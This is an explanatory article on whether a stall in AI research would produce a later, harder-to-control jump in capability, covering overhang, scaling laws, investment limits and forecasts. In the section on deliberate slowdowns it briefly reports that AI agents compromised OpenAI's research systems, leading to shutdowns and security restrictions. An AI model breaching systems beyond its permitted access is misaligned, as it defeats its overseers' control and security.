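# Would a stall in AI research lead to a later, harder-to-control jump in capability?

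## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly over the past decade, largely because companies have trained larger systems with more computing power. Many researchers expect this progress to lead eventually to superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, and some fear that people would lose control of it. Progress might slow down first and give the world time to prepare, and some people want to slow it on purpose. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation, to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group thinks that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

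The argument against this hope is that a stall would only postpone the danger and make it worse. A stall is a period of years in which the capabilities of the best AI systems improve far more slowly than before, whatever the cause. During those years chips and knowledge would accumulate, somebody would eventually find a way to use them, and progress would resume in a jump. *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* (Leicht, 2024) sets out most of this reasoning.

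No stall is under way in December 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put progress at roughly 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario of very fast development. *Our latest work*, from the research group Epoch AI, found that spending on computing power was growing fourfold a year at the AI company Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. The argument is therefore about what would follow if a stall began.

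### Premises and conclusion

In full, the argument has five premises:

1. At a given level of investment, returns to AI research diminish until progress stalls.
2. Usable resources, above all computing power, accumulate in the meantime.
3. Wealthy investors and governments pay for a different paradigm, that is, a different basic way of building AI.
4. The new paradigm uses the accumulated resources at once and produces a jump: progress in a short time that would have taken several years at the earlier rate.
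5. A jump is harder to control than steady progress.

The argument's conclusion is that a stall in AI research leads to a later jump in capability that is harder to control than uninterrupted progress would have been.

Premise 1 includes the words "at a given level of investment" because a company can offset diminishing returns for years by spending more. Leicht observed in 2024 that developers already needed ever more expensive computing power to keep capability rising steadily. The stall comes when spending can no longer grow fast enough to compensate. Premise 2 rests on the fact that many industries buy chips and energy, so both may keep getting cheaper or more plentiful while AI stalls.

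In Leicht's version, either a new paradigm or renewed investment can end the plateau, so it does not rely on premise 3 as stated above. The numbered argument is narrower because it requires someone to fund a new approach after the old one has fallen short of expectations.

To support premise 4, Leicht argues that if developers had invented today's language models when computing power was 100 times more cost-efficient, they could have scaled them up much faster, and governments would have had far less time to assess the risks and legislate. The writer Scott Alexander makes a related point in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. Five years passed between the invention of the transformer, the design behind current language models, and the release of ChatGPT, but companies spent most of that time scaling up, whereas the data centres would already exist for a paradigm invented in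 2030.

Alexander nevertheless expects no jump. Alexander thinks that if the present approach fails, the leading companies will spend a few months trying existing proposals, and progress will then resume where it stopped, at the same rate. Alexander therefore disagrees with premise 4 and, to some extent, with premise 1, because a few months of confusion hardly amount to a stall. Unused resources make a jump possible, but whether one occurs depends on how quickly developers can learn to use them.

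Premise 5 rests on the value of the time just before dangerous systems arrive. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman compares two years of steady progress with two years of no progress followed by an instantaneous leap to the same level. The leap removes the period in which safety researchers could have studied systems only slightly weaker than the dangerous ones. That period is probably worth more than the same amount of time earlier, when nobody can yet see what the dangerous systems will look like.

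The conclusion depends on all five premises. If each had an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were true, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%. This is a reason to be cautious about the argument, but hardly a reason to ignore it, because a loss of control would be so serious.

The five premises do not settle a further claim, that the stall would delay superintelligence compared with uninterrupted progress. "Later" in the conclusion means after the stall. If the jump made up for all the lost progress, there would be no overall delay, but if it made up for half, superintelligence would still arrive late. A new paradigm much better than the old one could, in principle, even bring superintelligence earlier than the old one would have. The whole argument about control is compatible with any of these outcomes.

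### Paradigm, overhang and effective compute

Most progress within a paradigm comes from refining it and from scaling, which means using more computing power and data. The current paradigm is the large language model, a system that learns from vast amounts of text and can then write, converse and program. Alexander describes AI's history as a family tree. Neural networks date from the 1950s, modern deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) from about 2010, the transformer from 2017, and models that reason step by step before they answer from 2024. A successor could branch off at any of these points. Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, two well-known critics of language models, disagree about where. LeCun thinks the first AI with general human abilities may still use deep learning, while Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else.

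How far back the branch lies affects both the chance of a jump and the usefulness of current safety methods. A close relative of the language model could probably run on existing chips straight away, which makes a jump more likely, but many existing safety methods might work on it too. A distant relative might need different hardware and years of engineering, but it would also be more likely to make current safety methods useless, a danger that Leicht raises for new paradigms in general.

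An overhang consists of resources, mainly computing power, that already exist and could raise capability quickly once someone can use them. In *Taboo "compute overhang"*, Stein-Perlman reports asking friends what "hardware overhang" meant and getting different answers. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. Stein-Perlman considers this definition useless because, with arbitrarily good methods, very little hardware would be enough. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* applies the term to running AI systems, not training them. If enough chips exist to run many powerful systems when the software arrives, the first such system will soon have many copies. A stall could therefore have two different effects, because spare chips could be used to train a more capable system and to run more copies of it.

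Estimates of an overhang's size depend on assumptions about growth. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling the computing power spent on research only doubles the pace of research. Over a five-year pause, computing power would then grow about 1,000-fold, and the pace of research at a given level of capability would grow 32-fold. On these assumptions, measuring an overhang in chips alone would overstate how much research would speed up.

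Better methods can substitute for chips, and researchers combine the two in a quantity called effective compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the usual definition:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a system. The efficiency gain is the factor by which better algorithms or data reduce the calculations needed for a given capability. If a company uses ten times as much computing power as before, and its improved methods need only a third as much for the same result, its effective compute rises 30-fold (10 × 3), or about one and a half orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). If training runs stay the same size during a stall while the chips available for them increase 100-fold, a new method that could use all those chips would raise effective compute 100-fold,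 not counting its efficiency gain.

The formula treats the efficiency gain as a single number, but the gain from a change of paradigm may vary with the amount of compute used. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, with 10<sup>15</sup> calculations and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. A new approach might therefore look unimpressive in a small test but be far more efficient in a large one. Estimates of effective compute made before the change would be of little help in predicting this.

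### Three kinds of stall

In a technical plateau, funding continues but the current approach yields little further improvement. Optical fibre went through one. Jeffrey Heninger recounts in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* that its performance levelled off until engineers got three separate changes to work together, then climbed quickly back to its earlier trend.

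A plateau can also be partial. Steven Byrnes believes that language models will stop short of transforming the world. *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* takes this belief as given and considers what it would imply about the danger from AI. In June 2026, Byrnes added a note regretting the word "plateau". He points out that chess programs improve with every version but still only play chess. Language models might likewise keep getting better at some things while remaining bad at others that matter more, and rising test scores would then hide the limit. Such a limit does not reassure Byrnes, because 10 or 20 years would be enough for researchers to invent and scale up a different technique.

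An AI winter is a stall in AI funding, and a fall of at least half in yearly investment is a workable threshold for one. The term dates from the 1970s and 1980s, when governments and companies cut their AI budgets after early systems disappointed them. Leicht describes how this might happen again if profits do not appear, with investors and technology companies cutting their spending whether or not the research is still promising.

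An imposed pause comes from law or agreement. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences temporarily banned all experiments with recombinant DNA, genetic material joined from different sources. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes a comparable pause for AI. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to hold back, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to Gan's summary, they make the agreement in 2029, stop development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040.

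Forecasts often group these cases together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes a scenario by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in which progress stalls by 2030. The possible causes include diminishing returns, a shortage of computing power, a drop in investment and a lack of breakthroughs. Grouping these causes matters little for describing AI in 2030, since its abilities would be much the same whichever one was at work, but the years after 2030 would differ a great deal depending on the cause.

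One reason is that different things accumulate in each kind of stall. In a technical plateau, companies may keep buying chips for some time, in the hope of a breakthrough or to serve existing customers. In an AI winter they buy fewer, and since AI is one of the main markets for advanced chips, progress in chips would probably slow too. Skilled people would leave the field. An imposed pause could increase or limit an overhang, depending on its terms. A cap on the size of training runs leaves everyone free to build data centres, whereas a measure that raises the price of computing power limits an overhang from the start.

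The stalls also end differently. A technical plateau ends when someone makes a discovery, which is unpredictable and may never happen. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the historical parallel of passenger aircraft, whose speed rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. An AI winter ends when investors return. An imposed pause ends when governments lift the rules or somebody evades them. Developers then already have a working method and need no new paradigm, so the argument doesn't need premise 3 in this case.

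Evidence about one kind of stall therefore does not automatically apply to another. Heninger looked for technologies that had leapt forward after an outside interruption and found no good example. That result is relevant to stalls caused by laws and treaties. It is much less relevant to technical plateaus, because Heninger deliberately excluded them, calling a plateau that a new paradigm breaks "a different concern than overhang due to AI policy". Likewise, optical fibre shows fast growth after a technical obstacle gives way, but this is not evidence that lifting a ban on AI would have the same effect.

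### Date and speed

A timeline is the calendar time until AI reaches a stated level of capability. Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to superintelligence. People often confuse the two, assuming that an early arrival must be sudden and a late one gradual.

Two imagined histories show the difference. Let one unit of capability be the progress AI makes in a year at the rate of the late 2020s. Suppose that human-level research ability is eight units above the level at the start of 2027, and superintelligence is ten units above it. In the smooth history, AI gains one unit every year. It matches human researchers at the end of 2034 and becomes superintelligent at the end of 2036, so the takeoff lasts two years.

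In the stalled history, AI gains two units by the end of 2028 and then nothing for seven years. A new paradigm arrives at the start of 2036 and brings eight units in twelve months. Superintelligence again arrives at the end of 2036, but AI matches human researchers only at the end of September, so the takeoff lasts three months. Governments and safety researchers have one-eighth as much time for this last stretch as in the other history.

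A stall can also delay superintelligence without changing the speed of takeoff. If AI progress resumed in 2036 at the old rate of one unit a year, superintelligence would arrive at the end of 2043, after a two-year takeoff. The jump in the stalled history is an example of full catch-up growth, in which faster progress after a stall returns a technology to its earlier trend line. Stein-Perlman expects reality to fall somewhere between full catch-up and resumption at the old rate, but doesn't know where.

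Forecasters treat date and speed separately. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland used his judgement to adjust a mathematical model's output, predicting a later start but faster progress after it. He moved the median date for AI that can take over all of a leading company's coding work from late 2030 to mid-2032. He also raised from 43% to 60% the chance that the step from there to superintelligence would take less than three years.

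Definitions of takeoff vary, so the figures do too. Gan measures takeoff from the automation of machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, a level below superintelligence. In Gan's illustrative scenario, this takes 18 months at full speed. Because better AI speeds up research, the first half of the distance takes about 15 months and the second half about three. Progress may therefore end in a rush even without a stall, so a defense of premise 5 requires showing that a jump after a stall would be worse than that rush.

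## How AI progress could stall

The argument starts from diminishing returns, the expectation that at a given level of investment, each further year of AI research will bring less improvement than the year before. Researchers describe this with two formulas, one for the computing power used in training and one for the search for better methods.

### Two forms of diminishing returns

A scaling law relates a system's error to its training compute. For a language model, the error measures how badly the model predicts the next word of a text. It falls as a small power of compute:

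L = a × C<sup>−α</sup>

Here L is the avoidable part of the error, C is training compute, and a and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Suppose α is 0.05. Ten times as much compute then multiplies L by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or about 0.89, a reduction of 11%. A company that moves from a $10 million training run to a $100 million run pays an extra $90 million for this reduction. The next 11% reduction costs an extra $900 million, and the one after that costs an extra $9 billion. Halving L takes about a million times as much compute.

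The other formula comes from economics. Charles Jones proposed in 1995 that the growth of knowledge depends on research effort and on how much people have already discovered. For AI it can take this form:

growth rate of A = k × E<sup>λ</sup> ÷ A<sup>β</sup>

As algorithms become more efficient, the same research effort may produce a smaller percentage gain. Suppose the percentage growth in efficiency is proportional to research effort and inversely proportional to the efficiency already reached. If a team of fixed size doubles efficiency in its first year, the next doubling takes two years and the one after that takes four. To keep doubling efficiency every year, the team has to double in size every year. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues found similar diminishing returns in many industries in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Doubling the density of computer chips,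 for example, took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

Under either formula, progress on a fixed budget keeps slowing but never stops completely. Suppose the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. A company with a fixed training budget then waits seven years for the tenfold increase in compute that brings an 11% improvement. A company that quadruples its compute every year gets the same improvement in 20 months. Someone who sees only the second company's steady progress may conclude that returns are not diminishing.

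### What slower growth in computing power would do

Neither formula shows how useful a lower error is in practice. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) therefore uses a more practical measure, the time horizon. This is the length of the software tasks that an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a person. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the time horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

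Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve according to Jones's formula, with computing power for experiments as the only research input. After a short adjustment, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute. Both factors in effective compute then grow only because companies have more computing power. Since the time horizon and computing power each grew at a steady rate from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that

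growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of compute

where c is a constant. If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon halves too. If a company that had quadrupled its compute every year froze its budget and gained only from cheaper chips, as in the example above, its time horizon would double about every 29 months instead of every seven. That would be a stall.

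Whitfill and colleagues tested one prediction of the model. Among systems that share the same algorithms, time horizon plotted against training compute on logarithmic axes should form a straight line, with the same slope for every family of systems. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 because each family includes models of several sizes trained in nearly the same way. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences between families and tests, and for 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model had used its compute. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times as much effective compute would make the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. But the line flattened somewhat at the top, and Whitfill and colleagues do not regard results from two families as decisive.

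The same slope gives an estimate of algorithmic progress. Growth in training compute explains part of the growth in time horizons, and better algorithms must explain the rest. This implies that algorithms became about 3.5 times as efficient each year. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2 to 37 times a year, so the estimate is weak evidence about whether compute or algorithms contributed more.

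One forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, under which its computing power grows more slowly from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone comes seven years later than under the simple trend. More distant milestones slip further because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. If the flattening in the test was real, week-long tasks at 50% reliability slip by seven years instead of two.

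All of this assumes that computing power limits research. The model excludes the possibility that AI systems do the research themselves and speed up progress without more chips. Adding human researchers to the formula changes little, since halving the growth of compute still slows the time horizon's growth by about 45%. But a company can add automated researchers much faster than it can hire people. For this reason, other forecasting models, including two that *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes, include automation as an input to research. The delays that Whitfill and colleagues predict are therefore plausible only while AI contributes little to its own development.

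### Limits around 2030

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, expects progress to taper off if AI has not transformed the economy by about 2030, because companies cannot keep increasing their use of power, chips and money at the present rate unless AI pays for the increase.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that, if the trends it describes continue, the largest models of 2030 will need investments of hundreds of billions of dollars and 1,000 times the compute of the largest models at the time of writing. Training them will take gigawatts of electricity, close to the average demand of a large city. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible because AI companies' revenues were tripling each year and could pay for it. But at unchanged prices, a further thousandfold increase in compute would cost hundreds of trillions of dollars, which is more than the world economy produces in a year. Cheaper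 chips would lower the cost, but chips improve far too slowly to make up the difference within a few years.

Construction time limits even a company with enough money. Epoch AI's best guess, in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between starting a project and finishing it. Investors also want to see returns before they commit to the next step, so longer projects slow growth. OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion of computing equipment when Epoch AI made the estimate, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, someone would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it until about 2035.

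*Slowdown After 2028* is more pessimistic, arguing that without a transformative commercial success, funding cannot sustain the current pace beyond about 2029, when natural text for training would also be running out. Repeating this decade's growth in training compute would then take until about 2050. *The case for AGI by 2030* similarly concludes that either AI reaches roughly human-level general ability by about 2030 or progress probably slows a good deal, although mixed outcomes are possible.

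Forecasters disagree about how sharp the taper would be. The *AI 2027* forecast assumed that computing power and algorithms would both keep improving exponentially after 2028, but at half their earlier rates. *Comments on AI 2027* includes a criticism that this assumption is implausible, and a reply that the figures were quick guesses with little effect on the median forecast. At half the earlier rate, AI would still make a year's worth of progress every two years, which would be a marked slowdown but hardly a stall. A stall would require growth to fall further, as it would if investors refused to raise spending at all.

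The taper also depends on AI not having paid off by about 2030, and the evidence of the past two years makes that condition less likely to hold.

### Claims of a wall, and what followed

People have claimed several times that AI progress was slowing. In 2023, some pointed to the gap of nearly three years between OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, compared with about one year between GPT-2 and GPT-3. In 2024, many commentators thought that training ever larger language models was bringing diminishing returns. According to 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a new approach was taking off at the time. Companies had begun to use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to teach models to reason through problems and complete tasks.

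The commentators may have been right about the old method, but they were wrong about AI as a whole, because companies found another use for their computing power before the slowdown had lasted long enough to count as a stall. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration on several measures, beginning around when the first reasoning models came out in 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x year* reports that time horizons were doubling about every 3.5 months, twice as fast as on the original trend. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI's o1 managed 40-minute tasks in December 2024, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks in February 2026.

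When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow* reported that a growing number of researchers considered language models a dead end and wanted new architectures. They may still prove right, but language models were still improving in late 2026.

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 reviewing internal data at Anthropic and interviewing about fifteen of its employees. Their main finding was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that most of the acceleration came from AI's help with the research, and it found no bottleneck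 holding progress back.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The estimate is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered it to 1.4. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Still, even the lowest estimate of the speedup is slightly above the earlier pace, so none of these figures suggests a stall.

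*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows why this doesn't refute the premise of diminishing returns. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Researchers need both labour and experiments to find better algorithms. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, labour has to rise by the square of that speed-up, or roughly four- to ninefold. The faster pace also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra puts the necessary increase by now at perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold from internal models.

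On Cotra's account, ideas are still getting harder to find, but a rapidly growing supply of automated labour makes up for it, much as growing budgets did before. The pace of progress then depends on that supply continuing to grow. If AI systems stopped becoming more useful to researchers, progress would slow again even if spending stayed constant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises METR's finding that no strong diminishing returns had appeared. This finding is compatible with Cotra's account as long as the supply of automated labour keeps growing fast enough.

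The findings also weaken the forecast by Whitfill and colleagues, whose model leaves out automated labour. They do not disprove it, because METR ruled out training compute as the explanation, but the model also depends on compute for experiments. Still, if METR's guess about AI's share is roughly right, a slowdown in chip purchases would now reduce the pace by less than the model predicts.

OpenAI has published similar evidence. In September, its *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI effort for every workday of human labour. Experiments per researcher had reached a record, though the available computing power had also grown. The company warned that computing power might limit progress more as other obstacles disappeared. A second instalment followed in November. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run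 checks*, it reported that AI agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks in inference, the running of trained models.

Such unevenness could slow progress. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of a research project without limit and leaves the last tenth unchanged, the whole project can go at most ten times as fast. For this reason, OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate. Most measurements of acceleration also come from tasks whose answers a computer can check, and Epoch AI cautions that other tasks may not have sped up as much. A partial plateau of the kind Byrnes describes could therefore occur while scores on checkable tasks keep rising.

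Recent forecasts have mostly moved towards faster progress. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Forecasts of a slowdown around 2030 are based on physical and financial limits that still apply, but AI could transform its own development before then.

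### Slowing down on purpose

A stall could also be deliberate. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. Chan and Huamani point out that METR was measuring the acceleration at Amodei's own company at the time.

OpenAI's experience that summer shows why a narrow restriction may slow progress very little. On July 20, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research systems, the company shut down part of its training infrastructure. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On August 7 it placed further security restrictions on Astra, one of its most capable models. In the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed, the number of chips used for Astra-class models fell by 59% over the following week.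 The number used for other models rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of the fall, because researchers had moved chips to work that the rules did not cover. This is weak evidence, since it covers one week at one company, but pausing work on a single type of model could well have the same result on a larger scale.

### Is AI investment a bubble?

Companies have to raise money for chips and data centres years before they earn anything from them, so they depend on investors' confidence.

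In 2023 the AI governance researcher Erich Grunewald estimated a 5% chance of an AI winter by 2030, defined as a fall of at least half in yearly investment. Grunewald thought a winter would most likely begin if AI systems stopped becoming more useful and profitable. The forecast also noted that corporate investment in AI seems to have fallen by 49% from 2014 to 2015, just short of the threshold, yet AI research went on to flourish. But frontier research was much cheaper then. A similar fall today would cancel training runs and data centres that cost billions of dollars, so it would be more likely to cause a stall. The forecast is also too old to serve as a current estimate.

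Revenue is the best evidence against a bubble. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold so far in 2026. OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so much of the apparent acceleration came from Anthropic becoming a larger part of the total. Todd leaves open whether Anthropic can keep up this rate as it grows.

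In early November 2026, Anthropic was preparing an initial public offering that Chan and Huamani wrote could be the biggest ever. A sale of that size depends on strong confidence among investors, who can be wrong.

Even fast-growing revenue may not keep up with spending. OpenAI could afford a threefold yearly increase in computing power for as long as its revenue also tripled. If revenue grew more slowly, the company would have to borrow more, find new investors or buy fewer chips. Investors can cover such a gap for a few years, but it widens quickly. If spending triples each year and revenue only doubles, the ratio of spending to revenue more than triples within three years.

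## What accumulates during a stall

If investors refused to raise spending further, AI companies would still own their chips, and an unchanged budget would buy more computing power every year. Researchers would also keep improving their methods, though more slowly. Whether this creates a dangerous overhang depends on how much accumulates and how much of it a new approach could use.

### Why a late arrival might be sudden

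The idea predates today's language models. By 2010, several AI researchers had forecast that human-level AI would probably exist before 2060. They expected computers more powerful than the human brain to become cheap within a few decades, and programmers to need about two more decades after that to write the software. Critics usually replied that having a fast computer doesn't mean knowing how to program it. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) considered what would follow if the critics were right.

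Sandberg summarised their answer in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). Since 1970, computing power had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. Better hardware had helped in fields such as chess and computer vision, but better software often seemed to bring larger gains. Sandberg argued that this was because AI needs rare insights, and experiments that researchers have to do one after another, so ten thousand people probably can't do in one year what a thousand could do in ten.

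If hardware is the obstacle, researchers build the first human-level AI as soon as they can afford a large enough computer. They have little computing power left for extra copies, so the AI's total output afterwards grows only about as fast as hardware does. If software is the obstacle, computers become powerful enough years before anyone works out the software. Suppose the necessary computer costs $1 billion at first, and computing power per dollar doubles every two years. Researchers who find the software right away can run one human-level AI for $1 billion, while those who find it 20 years later can run 1,024 for the same money, or a smaller number of faster ones, and set them all to work on improving AI.

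Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect human-level AI to come early and then improve gradually, while pessimists should expect it to come late and improve very suddenly. It seemed hard to argue coherently that it would come late but improve gradually. Sandberg also thought that most societies would be unprepared for a late arrival. After decades of disappointing results, few people would pay for protection against a breakthrough that looked unlikely, or want to slow chip progress as a precaution.

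This contrast is weaker for modern AI because training a language model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. A commenter on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips but could run it on about eight. At a similar ratio, a company that trained a human-level system as soon as it had enough chips could run more than a thousand copies on those same chips. A later arrival would multiply that already large number.

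The argument is also strongest if a single missing insight separates useless software from human-level AI. If the software instead improves in many small steps, each step uses the hardware available at the time, and weaker systems appear first. Human-level AI could then arrive late but fairly gradually.

### Unused hardware in chess

Chess is one of the few fields in which somebody has measured unused hardware. In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue narrowly beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke (2021) tested how little computing power Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, would need to play at Kasparov's level. Hippke had the program play a copy of itself that had half as much computing time, then kept halving the time, for twelve halvings in all. Over those halvings, Stockfish's Elo rating, the usual measure of playing strength,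 fell from 3,302 to 1,903. Kasparov's rating in 1997 was about 2,860.

In an earlier version of the test, Hippke had concluded that the program could have played as well as Kasparov on a 486 processor from 1994, three years before the match. The 2021 version used speeds measured on real old computers and moved the date to 1997. The chess programs of the time didn't play that well on an ordinary PC until about 2006. So for nearly a decade, people owned computers that could have challenged the world champion, and the only thing missing was the software.

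But no jump followed. The ratings of the best PC programs rose in a fairly straight line from the 1980s onwards, presumably because programmers found improvements a few at a time and so used up the overhang gradually. Chess shows that hardware capacity can go unused for years, but it is a poor example of a sudden jump in capability.

The test also shows that extra computing power can add very little. Doubling the program's computing power added 335 rating points when it was examining about 4,000 positions per move, but only 14 when it was examining nearly nine million. An overhang in chips therefore helps a method most when it is still short of computing power.

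Newer software also tends to make better use of newer machines. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke (2021) found that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much computing power to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Good home processors became only about eight times as fast in those years. Hippke estimated that computing power accounted for 30–50% of the progress and better algorithms for the rest.

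*How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* explains why the direction of such a test matters. Programmers write mainly for the computers of their own day. In a hypothetical case, a new program might beat an old one with 1% of the old hardware, while the old program might need 10,000 times the new hardware to compete. Similarly, AI researchers limited to small training runs during a stall could adapt their methods to those runs, and would then need time to readapt them when larger runs became possible.

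### A worked example

The effective compute of a training run is the product of three factors:

effective compute = spending × hardware per dollar × software efficiency

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth of training compute for leading language models at fivefold a year. That is 0.70 orders of magnitude, a unit used here because adding orders of magnitude is easier than multiplying large numbers. The growth includes both higher spending and better chips. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, and the computing performance a dollar buys has grown 1.49-fold a year.

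Growth in software efficiency is much less certain. A newsletter from Epoch AI gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. Tenfold growth adds 1.00 order of magnitude a year, which brings the growth of effective compute before the stall to 1.70 orders a year.

Suppose a technical plateau lasts five years and spending stays flat. If chips keep improving at the present rate, the same budget buys 7.3 times as much computing power at the end, a gain of 0.87 orders of magnitude. Suppose also that software improves by half an order of magnitude a year, half its former rate, which adds 2.50 orders over the five years. The combined gain is 3.37 orders, or about 2,300-fold. The same gain would have taken 2.0 years at the old combined rate of 1.70 orders a year.

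During the plateau, this increase adds little capability because the current approach no longer benefits from it. It forms an overhang only if a new approach can use it. Chips would probably be the easiest part to reuse. Better training data might also help any system that learns from text, but improvements specific to the transformer might be useless. If no software carries over, the remaining 0.87 orders of magnitude equal about six months of progress at the pre-plateau rate.

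The table shows results under different assumptions. The middle columns are in orders of magnitude, and the last two convert the total into years of progress at the old rate. One of those two uses the tenfold estimate for software, and the other uses 3.5-fold because *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites three estimates between threefold and fourfold.

| Five-year stall | Spending | Hardware | Software | Total | Years, software at 10× | Years, software at 3.5× |
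|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat spending | 0 | 0.87 | 2.50 | 3.37 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Flat spending, no software carries over | 0 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Spending grows 30% a year | 0.57 | 0.87 | 2.50 | 3.94 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Spending collapses, then returns to its old level | 0 | 0.43 | 1.25 | 1.68 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The figures are illustrative. Using the lower of the two software estimates changes them little, because it shrinks the overhang but also slows the earlier progress against which the table measures it. The assumption that software progress continues at half its old rate matters more.

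Spending is unlikely to grow much faster than in the third row. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), investment in AI chips and data centres was nearly $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world economy. If it grew by 30% a year, it would reach about $3.7 trillion a year after five years. Few investors would pay that much for an approach that had stopped improving, unless existing systems were already very profitable.

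The last row describes an AI winter. It assumes that chips improve at half their present logarithmic rate and software at a quarter, because both lose funding. The overhang is half as large as with flat spending, but more of it may become available at once. If training budgets fell by nine-tenths and then returned to their old level, the return alone would multiply training compute by ten. Much of this increase would only restore what was lost during the winter. It would also take time. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build.

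The hardware figure is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* gives a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66% a year. At those rates, a dollar would buy between 4.7 and 12.6 times as much computing power after five years. Growth has also been uneven. Performance per dollar grew only about 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as companies switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The average looks more reliable over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300, which came into use in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 was in 2016, also a gain of about 49% a year.

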